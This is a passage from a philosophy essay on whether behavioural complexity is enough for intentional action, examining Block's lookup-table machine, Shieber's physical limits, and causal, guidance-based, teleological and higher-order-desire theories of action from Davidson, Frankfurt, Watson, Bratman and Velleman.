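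In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening message, then one reply to each message that could follow, and so on. This takes less space because conversations with the same opening share a branch.

Both versions can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so both are intelligent by the behaviourist's definition. Block holds that they have "the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He allows that a machine that people build could have an intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, just as children's intelligence is their own rather than their parents'.

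A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but only because somebody at the other end hears the questions. The lookup-table machine's programmers finish their work before the conversation starts and never learn what the judge types. The capacity to reply therefore belongs to the machine, as the definition requires.

One objection is that Block has merely redefined "intelligent". He answers with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until we learn his method. We then change our minds about Jones, but not about what "genius" means, because in the ordinary sense of the word someone can perform like a genius without being one.

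Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its tape, so its essential fault is not that it copies its programmers. It lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he cannot say much about what this is. He also allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

### The size of the table

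Suppose that the keyboard has 100 characters and each message is 500 characters long. The number of possible messages is

100⁵⁰⁰ = (10²)⁵⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰

and allowing shorter messages adds only about 1%. The tree needs a reply to each of them. Each reply can be followed by another 10¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, so the second turn needs 10²⁰⁰⁰ replies and the fiftieth needs 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Most of these messages are gibberish. McDermott limits the judge mainly to the 10,000 most common English words and still gets about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn, or more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible fifty-turn conversations. The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides one Planck length long, roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres.

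### From intelligence to intentional action

Block argues only about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, not being clever. To reach a conclusion about intentional action, we need a further argument:

1. Anything that acts intentionally has beliefs, desires or intentions that help to produce its action.
2. The machine has no such states.
3. So the machine does nothing intentionally.

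O'Brien's conditions for intentional agency support the first premise, as does Davidson's view that beliefs and desires cause intentional actions. Block accepts the second, since he says in a note that his machine has no mental states. But the second premise does not follow just because the machine's clever remarks are someone else's. Block imagines a person who understands only English but has memorised replies in Chinese. This person utters every sentence on purpose, even though the wit is not their own. Like Davidson's man at the light switch, they do one thing that is intentional under one description ("uttering the next memorised sentence") but not under another ("making a joke about the emperor").

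The best candidate for an intention in the machine is its current place in the tree. Suppose the judge asks to be reminded at the end of the hour to phone his sister, and fifty minutes later the machine prints a reminder. A person would have formed an intention and kept it, and the machine's place in the tree after the request also leads to the reminder. But that place corresponds to the whole conversation so far, not to the request in particular. Two different conversations that contain the same request lead to different places, which have nothing relevant in common except the reminders stored further down. Erasing one of those reminders changes only one conversation, whereas a person who loses the intention will not give the reminder however the conversation goes. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom McDermott quotes, similarly complain that the machine's earlier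 states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones.

This supports the second premise only if an intention must be a distinct state that produces behaviour. If an intention is just a pattern in what a system would do, the table has that pattern and therefore has intentions. Block thinks that cases such as the perfect actors have already refuted this kind of view about beliefs and desires. If he is right, the step to intentional action works, but it relies on those older objections as well as on the machine.

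Most intentional actions are not typed, so the argument also has to cover bodily movement. Block claims that we could digitise all of a person's sensory input finely enough to make no difference to behaviour. There would then be finitely many possible inputs in any limited period, so a table could control a robot that flips switches and catches balls exactly as a person would. If this robot intends nothing, even a complete range of behaviour is not sufficient for intentional action.

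### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The lookup-table machine would be too large for the universe, but Block argues that behaviourists were analysing a concept, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute an analysis. Pruss (2024) makes the same point about an imaginary woman called Alice. A finite table of her answers is possible as long as there is a fact about how she would answer each question at each stage of a conversation, even though nobody could collect or store the answers.

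This is a good reply to anyone who offers a definition. But according to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that a machine thinks if it does well in his game in the actual world. A machine that cannot exist in the actual world would not refute that claim.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a lookup table could last in our universe. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. He estimates that the universe could store at most about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. English has an entropy of about 1 bit per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ likely messages of n characters. A table with an entry for each runs out of space when

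2ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰, so n = 200 × log₂ 10 ≈ 664 characters

or about 130 words. At 200 words a minute, the judge needs about 40 seconds to say that much. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduces the limit to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time that signals take to cross the machine. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last less than 6 seconds.

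Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

A machine might still pass a single test by luck, so Shieber proposes running many tests chosen at random. If a system can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Behaviour and some physics can therefore give overwhelming evidence that a real system is not a lookup table. This evidence does not show that the system has intentions, since many other mechanisms remain possible.

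Block mentions one such mechanism, which combines a smaller set of conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's and might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and distracted. McDermott objects that nobody has shown how such tricks could shrink the table far enough. If "tricks" means programming techniques, any program that holds a good conversation consists of tricks, and the example no longer shows anything about lookup tables.

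### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. On his view, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Defending such a position requires finding a difference in behaviour that matters, and the obvious candidates are not very convincing.

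The table runs out of replies after an hour, but a person could carry on. Block answers that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. We might say that a person with unlimited memory and no boredom could go on indefinitely, but that describes mental mechanisms, which a behaviourist's definition must not mention. The table also cannot discuss this morning's news, but neither could an intelligent person who had been cut off from the world for twenty-five years.

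Judges who compared notes could also expose the tree version, because it always gives the same replies to the same messages. But McDermott points out that any physical system would do this if we could reset it exactly to its starting state. A behaviourist might also object that typed words are cut off from the things they are about, whereas a person who says "I'll put the light on" normally goes and does it. This objection applies only to the machine that types, since Block's robot could turn the light on too.

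### The table as an optimised program

McDermott defends the machine itself. He assumes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind accurately, with the same beliefs and intentions, though perhaps without consciousness. If no such program is possible, he argues, then any machine that passes the test lacks a mind, and nobody needs the table to prove it. The program repeats a loop in which it reads a message, works out a reply from its stored knowledge and updates that knowledge. An automatic tool could turn it into a lookup table as follows:

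1. Replace the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for every possible message.
2. In each branch, where the message is now fixed, work out the reply and the updated knowledge in advance, and write the reply into the branch.
3. Do the same for the next turn, starting from the updated knowledge, until the hour is used up.
4. Delete the stored knowledge, which no longer affects any reply.

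Programmers use small-scale versions of these steps to make software run faster. The steps need no creativity and never change the program's replies. McDermott therefore finds no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that we should attribute to the table any mental states we attribute to the original program, including intentions. In his view, calling the machine stupid because its lookup routine is stupid mistakes one part of the system for the whole.

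The absence of a sharp boundary proves little, because a man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference. The second step of the conversion is a more serious problem, because the tool has to carry out the program's own reasoning about each branch to find the reply. If the program thinks, it does so during this step, more than 10¹⁸'⁰⁰⁰ times, before the judge has typed a word. McDermott rules out a table that human actors wrote by imagining every conversation, because it would only pass on the actors' thoughts after a delay. A table that the tool wrote by running a thinking program seems to pass on that program's thoughts in the same way. His argument gives us a reason to attribute intentions to the program while the tool is running it, but not to the resulting table.

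### Which complexity?

McDermott is right that a simple lookup doesn't make the table trivial. A table made from his program replies to every possible message exactly as the program does, so the two have equal behavioural complexity on any measure. A large enough table can copy the behaviour of any system with finitely many possible inputs and outputs in a limited time. If the table intends nothing, no level of behavioural complexity that such a system can reach is sufficient for intentional action. This result is stronger than the one from the coin-tossing machine, because the table's behaviour is as organised as a person's.

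The machine's inner complexity depends entirely on the measure. For fifty turns of 500 characters each, the figures are roughly:

| What we measure | Lookup machine |
|---|---|
| Stored replies | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |
| Bits needed to record its current place in the tree | 166,000 |
| Processing for each reply | Find a match and print |
| Description length, if a short program generates the table | About that of the program |
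| Description length, if coin tosses chose between two equally sensible replies at every point | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ bits |

The second figure is about 21 kilobytes, so an ordinary laptop has far more possible states than the tree has places. The last two rows describe machines that work in the same way and converse equally well. The description length of the first table is small because

K(table) ≤ K(program) + K(instructions for trying every message) + c

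where K is description length and c is a small constant. The coin tosses in the second table allow no such shortcut. Block would call both machines unintelligent, since they process information in the same elementary way. His verdict therefore cannot depend on the table's description length.

If we want a measure that excludes the table, storage is the natural choice. McDermott, Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, in effect require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. This is sensible, because a small program that can cope with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages must use general methods instead of stored answers. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, similarly argue that passing the Turing test is a trivial computational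 problem, and that the practical difficulty of passing it is what sheds light on the human mind.

To work, the requirement must limit the size of the running machine, because the table may have quite a short description. The requirement also sets a maximum on storage, which does not support the sufficiency claim.

Block considers a similar amendment, urged on him by Dennett, which requires an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. He replies that this already concedes psychologism, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also argues that if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify, while requiring a system to avoid it altogether may exclude human beings, since our own methods may only postpone it. He calls the amendment ad hoc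 as well. Shieber disagrees with this last charge, because a ban on exponential storage is a precise way of requiring that the system has not memorised its replies. Shieber seems right that the amendment is not ad hoc, but it is still a condition on inner processing.

A limit on size may not be enough. Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and makes a robot move as you would. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it need not grow with the length of the conversation. Block suggests that when you do philosophy, this computer is only calculating the paths of particles. This claim is much less obvious than his verdict on the lookup table, and it resembles John Searle's "Chinese room" argument that manipulating symbols is not understanding. Block made a similar claim about a computer that simulates a person's psychology, but told Shieber in 2002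 that the latter claim went too far.

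## How an action must be caused to be intentional

If Block is right about his lookup-table machine, whether a system acts intentionally depends partly on what happens inside it. The causal theory, the most widely held theory of intentional action, specifies which inner states matter and requires them to cause the behaviour. Its main difficulty is that these states can cause the right movement without making it an intentional action. The causal process in such cases can be just as complex as in intentional action, so any attempt to define intentional action by complexity faces the same difficulty.

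### Reasons as causes

Davidson gave the causal theory its modern form in 1963. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge) towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason. In one of his examples, a man saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that sawing it will help.

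A primary reason justifies an action only in the sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. The agent need not think the action worth doing. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and finally gives in, without ever believing that it is worth doing.

Davidson also claimed, more controversially, that the primary reason causes the action. A. I. Melden, one of several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, argued that this was impossible because a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and nobody can signal a turn on purpose without wanting or intending to signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses sunburn to explain the mistake in this argument. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun's rays and the burn are separate things.

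Davidson's argument that reasons cause actions starts from the fact that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both from Gus the barber. Either reason would justify the trip, but suppose he goes only for the haircut. Davidson can say this is true because Larry's desire for a haircut, with his belief that he could get one there, caused him to go. Davidson challenges anyone who denies that reasons are causes to find another explanation. Measuring complexity doesn't provide one, because Larry could take the same walk, with the same beliefs and desires, for either reason.

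Larry might even be wrong about why he went. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and wants both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, but is mistaken about which motive led them to do it. The reasons a language model gives for its output may likewise differ from what caused that output.

Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, objects that the causal theory guarantees only that some physical cause corresponds to the reason, and does not let us identify which reason it was. This would be a serious fault in a method for discovering people's reasons, but Davidson was asking what makes it true that Larry went for the haircut, and a fact can make that true even if nobody can discover it.

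Most causal theorists now hold that the primary reason, a desire and a belief, causes an intention, which then causes the movement. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone can want clean teeth, believe that they need a dentist to get them, and still not go until they form the intention to. Some critics object that this chain of states leaves out the agent. Anscombe's account instead centres on the agent's knowledge of what they are doing.

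### The climber and the gunman

Davidson also described the best-known problem for his own theory, which philosophers call causal deviance. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to rid himself of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief justify letting go, in the thin sense, and they cause his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally.

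Davidson's climber never chooses to let go, so he may seem to lack only an intention. In Di Nucci's version (*Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013), the climber does form the intention to drop his partner, and this intention unnerves him. We can then compare him with a climber who lets go on purpose.

| | Unnerved climber | Deliberate climber |
|---|---|---|
| Mental states at the start | Wants to be rid of the weight; believes that letting go will do it; intends to let go | The same |
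| Movement | The hand opens | The same |
| Outcome | The other man falls | The same |
| Route | The intention causes panic, and panic loosens the grip | The intention causes a command to the hand, and the hand carries it out |
| Intentional? | No | Yes |

The two climbers differ only in the causal chain that led each to let go, and the two chains can be equally complex. If one were simpler, we could add steps or connections to it without changing our verdict about who let go on purpose and who let go out of panic.

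The unnerved climber is a counterexample to the claim that complexity is sufficient for intentional action, because his brain is as complex as anyone's and the opening of his hand is not intentional under any description. Enough complexity may still make a system capable of intentional action without making everything it does intentional, but this weaker claim does not explain the difference between the climbers.

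In another example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and his attempt caused the death, but he did not kill the victim intentionally. He did fire the gun intentionally, so his action is intentional under at least one description, which is all we need a complexity measure to detect.

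Davidson was unsure whether the problem of the pigs could be solved, but thought the climber's case insurmountable. We could require that the climber's desire and belief make him want to loosen his hold, and that this want cause the movement. But this want, too, might cause the movement by unnerving him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action.

### Matching the plan

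One solution to the case of the pigs, proposed by David Armstrong, is to require that the causal chain roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire a bullet, which would hit and kill the victim. The killing does not meet the requirement because the pigs were not part of that reasoning.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser developed this idea in 1994 into a full definition, which Di Nucci quotes. On their view, an agent intentionally does something if and only if:

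1. The agent does it, and doing it is an action.
2. The agent suitably follows, and so is guided by, a plan contained in an intention.
3. The actual process does not differ significantly from the one that the agent's evidence indicated, or the agent's success shows a reliable skill.
4. The agent's route is a reliable means in the circumstances, and its reliability depends on the agent's control over whether they succeed.

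Di Nucci argues that matching a plan is not enough to make an action intentional. Suppose the gunman plans to kill his victim by hitting him in the chest. The bullet hits the victim's chest, but a bullet-proof vest stops it. The impact knocks him over, and he falls onto a knife and dies. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill him, but we could then invent another accident, and the plan would soon become more detailed than any people actually have.

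In another of Di Nucci's examples, Ian's bullet kills Jen exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and steers it into her. Ian therefore does not kill her intentionally. This is a good objection to plan matching alone but a weaker one to the full definition. The third condition excludes the case because Ian's evidence did not point to a superhero and the shot does not show a reliable skill.

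The definition therefore depends heavily on skill, reliability and control. It also uses the word "suitably" five times without saying what makes something suitable. Because its first condition assumes that the agent has performed an action, the definition cannot explain why the unnerved climber has not performed one.

### Proximate causes and sensitivity

Mele handles cases like the climber's by requiring the intention to be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing like panic in between. According to Löhrer, Mele imagines "Promethean" agents whose brains block any command signal that comes from a nervous state. Only signals that an intention triggers directly can reach their muscles, so they can never drop a rope out of nervousness.

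Löhrer objects that nervous people often act intentionally. An athlete may perform at their best only because the intention to do so excites them. A defender of Mele could reply that excitement can improve a performance while the intention still controls it. A more basic difficulty is that signals in the brain, nerves and muscles always come between an intention and the movement of a hand. We still need to know why an action can be intentional when it is caused through these signals but not when it is caused through panic.

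A plausible answer is that nerve signals pass on the details of an intention, whereas panic does not. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop have defended versions of this view, and *Four Objections to the Standard Story of Action (and Four Replies)* (Smith 2012) later defended another. The view requires the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends and to the conditions. If the deliberate climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, his hand would have opened slowly. If the rope had been sticky, he would have released it differently. The unnerved climber's grip would have failed in the same way whatever the details of his intention.

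Sensitivity concerns what would have happened if the intention had been different, so it may not be detectable from what did happen. In both cases the record is of one hand opening once, and we cannot tell from any measure of that record's complexity which climber had control of his hand.

McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that these chains are deviant because the cause is not proportional to the effect. Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality requires a cause to include what the effect needed, but not much more. The climber's hand would presumably have slipped after any sufficiently horrifying thought, so his intention was more specific than the slip required.

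Markus Schlosser similarly argues that the intention must cause the movement because of its content, and that panic breaks this connection because it has no content. Torbjörn Tännsjö replies that when we kick a ball, many small movements of the leg do not respond to the content of our wish to kick it. But these movements would generally change if we wanted to kick the ball harder or to the left. Tännsjö's reply is therefore a weaker objection to the sensitivity condition than to Schlosser's view, since the sensitivity condition does not require the agent to have every small movement in mind.

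Peacocke himself described the hardest case for sensitivity in 1979. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and deliberately stimulates her nerves so that her body moves as she intended. If she had intended a different movement, he would have produced that one. The movement is fully sensitive to her intention, but Peacocke denies that it is her action, because agents must originate their own actions. He therefore excludes any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

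Bishop's example suggests that this exclusion is too broad. An assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The causal chain runs through his intentional action, but it is still the patient who moves her arm. Bishop explains the difference by feedback, which is information about how the movement is going. In the assistant's case, feedback returns to the patient, who can adjust the movement. In Peacocke's case, it goes to the neurophysiologist, if it goes to anyone. Bishop therefore requires any feedback to return to the agent's own brain.

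*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out that the neurophysiologist could send the information on to the patient. Bishop's conditions would then hold, although the case otherwise looks the same. The paper also imagines an agent who receives misleading feedback from mirrors and fake images but happens to move as she intends. To exclude this case, Bishop would have to require that the feedback come from the movement itself.

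It is less clear that the patient fails to act once the neurophysiologist sends everything back. If he decides each time whether to cooperate, she resembles someone whose requests another person always grants. But if he carries out her intentions as dependably as a nerve would, his role is much like the assistant's, and there is less reason to deny that she moves her own arm. Sensitivity and feedback explain what goes wrong for the climber, but they do not determine how much independence a second person can have before the action stops being the patient's.

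### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a person acts if the movement is under their guidance while it happens. He thought it a mistake to look for the difference between actions and other movements in what happens beforehand. As Di Nucci explains, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course can be adjusted to compensate for interference, and when the cause of the interference does not itself explain the adjustments. A person acts when these adjustments amount to their own guidance of the behaviour.

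The adjustments need not happen. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. If he had fainted at the top of the hill, the car might have followed the same path without any guidance.

The unnerved climber does not guide his hand in this sense, because his grip would have failed even if he had changed his mind as the rope began to slip. The deliberate climber could have stopped halfway and held on. Guidance explains the difference better than Mele's proximate cause does, because it allows an agent to be nervous and still in control.

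Di Nucci applies the same explanation to the gunman, arguing that because he cannot control the pigs, he does not kill intentionally. But a gunman cannot control a bullet after firing it either, and a good shot who hits the target still kills intentionally. We can use guidance to determine whether the gunman pulled the trigger himself. To explain why he kills intentionally when the bullet causes the death but not when the pigs do, we also need something like Mele and Moser's conditions about skill and reliable means.

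### Goals in place of causes

Some philosophers reject the causal theory. According to *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, George Wilson proposed that someone does something intentionally if and only if they do it in order to do something. Theories that explain actions by their goals are called teleological. Davidson would probably accept Wilson's statement but ask what "in order to" means, if not that a desire and a belief caused the action in the right way.

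Scott Sehon explains goal-directed behaviour with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Free Will and Action Explanation*, his central idea is that if someone's behaviour is directed at a goal, then, other things being equal, they would have behaved differently if the goal had required it. The goal must also have some value for the agent, and the behaviour must be an appropriate way to reach it, given what the agent believes.

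Sehon's approach offers an answer to Davidson's challenge. If Gus had run out of cream soda, Larry would still have gone. If Gus had stopped cutting hair, Larry would have gone somewhere else. These facts suggest that his goal was the haircut. The approach also deals with the unnerved climber. If dropping his partner had required undoing a clip, his panic would not have made him undo it.

According to the review, counterfactuals probably cannot settle what someone's goal is. Suppose Joe turns up his radio, either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat, and would have turned it up even if his wife had been out. This doesn't show that he did it to scare the cat, because he may have done it to annoy his wife and would have turned to scaring the cat only in her absence. Sehon answers that the counterfactuals themselves depend on facts about goals, which do not reduce to anything else. He therefore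 replies to Davidson's challenge simply that Larry went for the haircut because the haircut was his goal. Löhrer calls the result a stalemate, since each side points to a fact that the other does not accept as basic.

In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru agrees that critics of the causal theory have met Davidson's challenge, but raises another. People regularly do what they have reason to do, which is unsurprising if reasons cause actions but looks like an enormous coincidence if they do not. This argument supports the causal theory's claim that reasons cause actions, but leaves open how they must cause an action for it to be intentional.

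The neurophysiologist case is also a problem for teleological theories. In Mele's version, Martians read Norm's intention to climb a ladder, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his body up it. They would release him if he showed any sign of changing his mind. Norm's movements fit his goals, so Sehon's teleological theory has to count them as his action. Sehon accepts this, partly because we would hold Norm responsible if the Martians had moved his finger to fire a gun at someone he intended to kill. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that we would hold Norm responsible only if we already thought that he had acted.

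Sehon compares Norm with Jane, whose finger is paralysed. Doctors install a device that detects when she is about to move the finger and makes it move as she planned. Sehon thinks that Jane moves it herself, but the critic thinks that in such a case the device may be what moves the body. Sehon seems to have the better case. If the device counts as what moves Jane's finger because it relays her intention, then ordinary nerves would seem to count as what moves everyone else's fingers, since they relay intentions too.

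### Self-correcting machines

One could object that guidance only replaces one kind of complexity with another. On this view, guided behaviour is behaviour with a more complicated pattern, in which deviations lead to corrections.

But correction often makes behaviour simpler. Suppose that 100 gusts of wind push a hand off its line, each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. Without correction the errors accumulate, and the hand's final position has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 millimetres. If the hand makes up half of its current error before each gust, the standard deviation settles at

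1 / √(1 − ½²) ≈ 1.15 millimetres

If the gusts follow a bell curve, guidance reduces an observer's uncertainty about the hand's final position by log₂(10/1.15) ≈ 3.1 bits. By this measure, guidance has made the movement less complex.

The objection is still partly right, because a simple machine can follow the rule "make up half of the error". A car's cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the set speed, and opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. It does not intend to travel at 100 kilometres an hour, but it meets Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour. It also passes the counterfactual part of Sehon's test, since it would have closed the throttle if keeping to the set speed had required that.

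Frankfurt anticipated this problem. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and the process corrects itself, but the person does not widen them. A mechanism that we cannot identify with the person guides the process. Frankfurt's account therefore works only if we can tell when feedback belongs to the agent.

A variation on the climber example suggests how to tell. Suppose that panic sets off a reflex that opens his hand and keeps correcting it, so that if the rope sticks, the hand opens wider. The movement now has feedback and reaches the result he intends. But if he changes his mind and wants to hold on, the reflex keeps opening his hand, whereas a climber who was letting go deliberately would close his. The two feedback loops could use the same rule and have the same number of parts, but the deliberate climber's loop corrects towards whatever he now intends, while the reflex corrects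 towards an open hand regardless of his intention.

The feedback must also serve an intention, not just a setting. A driver who intends to keep to 100 kilometres an hour will give up that aim on learning that a passenger is about to be sick, because the intention depends on the driver's other beliefs and desires. The cruise control keeps its set speed until somebody changes it. Requiring an intention means relying again on the mental states at the centre of Davidson's theory. Di Nucci hopes to explain action by guidance without treating such states as its causes, but without them it is hard to say why the driver acts intentionally and the cruise control does not.

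A creature can also guide its movements without acting intentionally. Frankfurt's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs, so it is active in a way that the unnerved climber is not, even if the spider has no reason to cross the table.

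## Whether higher levels of thought make the agent the source

Frankfurt's spider guides its own legs as it crosses the table, but it presumably cannot ask itself whether it wants to cross. People can, and several philosophers think this ability explains how an action can come from the agent and not just from something inside the agent, such as panic or a craving. Their theories are the best case for defining intentional action by cognitive complexity, because each describes a particular kind of inner organisation instead of merely requiring a large amount of it. O'Brien reports their general claim that if the psychology that produces an action is complex in the right way, mental events and their effects alone can explain the agent's part in it.

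### Desires about desires

Frankfurt presented his version in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. The doctor does not want to act on the craving, and may make sure that he cannot get the drug. Other people want a particular desire to move them to act, such as a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other desires. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

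Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", and thinks that all young children and non-human animals with desires are wantons. A wanton can be very intelligent and deliberate carefully about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. In Frankfurt's view, even a lot of complex reasoning is not enough to make something a person, because a person must also have attitudes about their own motives.

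He illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and cannot help taking the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving but always fails to resist it. Because he sides with his desire to abstain, he can meaningfully describe the craving as a force other than his own. The wanton addict may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, none of them has a free will, but the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will because he has made the craving his own.

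A theory that includes only the desire for the drug and the belief that a syringe will deliver it cannot distinguish these men. Yet all three may find a dealer, fill the syringe and inject themselves on purpose. Intentional action therefore does not require second-order volitions, which Frankfurt introduced to explain personhood and free will. They might still help to explain when an action is fully the agent's own.

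### One more desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. Adding it to the unwilling addict's conflict increases the number of competing desires without explaining why this one represents him and the craving does not. He might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, which would make him a wanton at that level. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

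Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He answered that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question. Watson replied that if this only means the person refuses to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary. He added that if the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action, and the levels are unnecessary.

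The objection applies to any attempt to produce an agent by adding levels. In a chemical plant, one controller may measure the temperature of a tank and set the target for a second controller, which regulates the flow of steam. Engineers could add a third controller to set the target for the first, and so on. Each addition makes the system more complex, but the plant never comes to endorse its flow of steam. Frankfurt could reply that the controllers' targets are not desires. That is true, but then we need an account of what makes something a desire, and adding levels does not provide one.

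Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good about doing so. A person's values, together with their factual beliefs, lead to judgements about what is best to do, all things considered. People act freely to the extent that these values also move them to act. Watson thinks that we usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that our answer then gives us a reason to want the matching desire to prevail. Second-order volitions therefore result from valuing rather than forming its basis.

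Values also have an authority that a further desire lacks. We can reject some of our values in light of others, but we cannot reject all of them at once, because we would have no standpoint left from which to do it. But our values may still not be our own in every sense. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson points out that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he concedes that brainwashing is a problem for his own theory too. If someone implanted all of a person's values and desires, the two could match perfectly.

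### Plans and the desire for reasons

Michael Bratman's theory gives certain attitudes authority because of what they do over time. He begins with the ordinary intention to do something later. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has to choose between holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach and finds them equally attractive. Forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach settles the matter, even though the person still doesn't think it is the better choice. The intention also coordinates later conduct, since the traveller can now book a hotel and decide what to pack. It has to be fairly stable to do either job, because there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind tomorrow.

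A person can consistently want to take two holidays while knowing that only one is possible, but cannot consistently intend to take both. Bratman later applied this idea about intention to policies about which considerations to count as reasons, such as a policy of giving no weight to a wish for revenge. These policies connect a person's plans and projects over many years, and he argues that they help to constitute where the person stands. This is a better answer to Watson than an extra level of desire, because it explains why a policy has more authority than a passing urge.

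Many intentional actions, such as catching a falling glass, need no prior plan. According to the encyclopedia, Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that we need a special state of future-directed intention to explain rational planning. He holds that the requirements of reason are the same for carrying out a plan as for any action already under way. If he is right, planning is intentional action on a longer timescale and does not add a new kind of state.

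David Velleman looked for a mental state that could play the part of the agent. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he accepted the usual causal chain from desires and beliefs to movements, but thought it could all occur without the agent fully taking part. One of his examples, which Jennifer Hornsby mentions in *Agency and Alienation*, is a person who later explains their behaviour by saying "It was my resentment speaking". In full-blooded action, Velleman argued, the agent also assesses competing motives and adds weight to some of them. He proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons does this by strengthening whichever motives seem to provide the best reasons.

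The desire to follow reasons has an advantage over Frankfurt's second-order volitions. I can step back from a craving or an ambition and ask whether to act on it. But if I ask whether to act on my desire to follow reasons, I am already looking for a reason, so that desire is motivating my question. In Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, acting for a reason depends on an aim that all action shares. Ward describes a version of this view in which an agent is a system driven to act in ways that make sense to itself.

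Velleman may well have found a motive that we cannot disown while deliberating, but it does not follow that this motive is the agent or plays the agent's role. Nobody can check their memory without relying on some of it, but a person is not their memory. Some intentional actions also do not need this motive's support. Davidson's man who finally drinks a can of paint does so on purpose, although he never thinks it worth doing.

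### Intentions as constraints

Alicia Juarrero's *Dynamics in Action* (1999) argues that philosophers have misunderstood action because they think of every cause as something like one billiard ball striking another. Juarrero models a person as a complex dynamical system, in which many interacting parts form patterns that in turn limit what the parts do. On this model, an intention is a pattern that makes some movements more likely than others until the action is finished.

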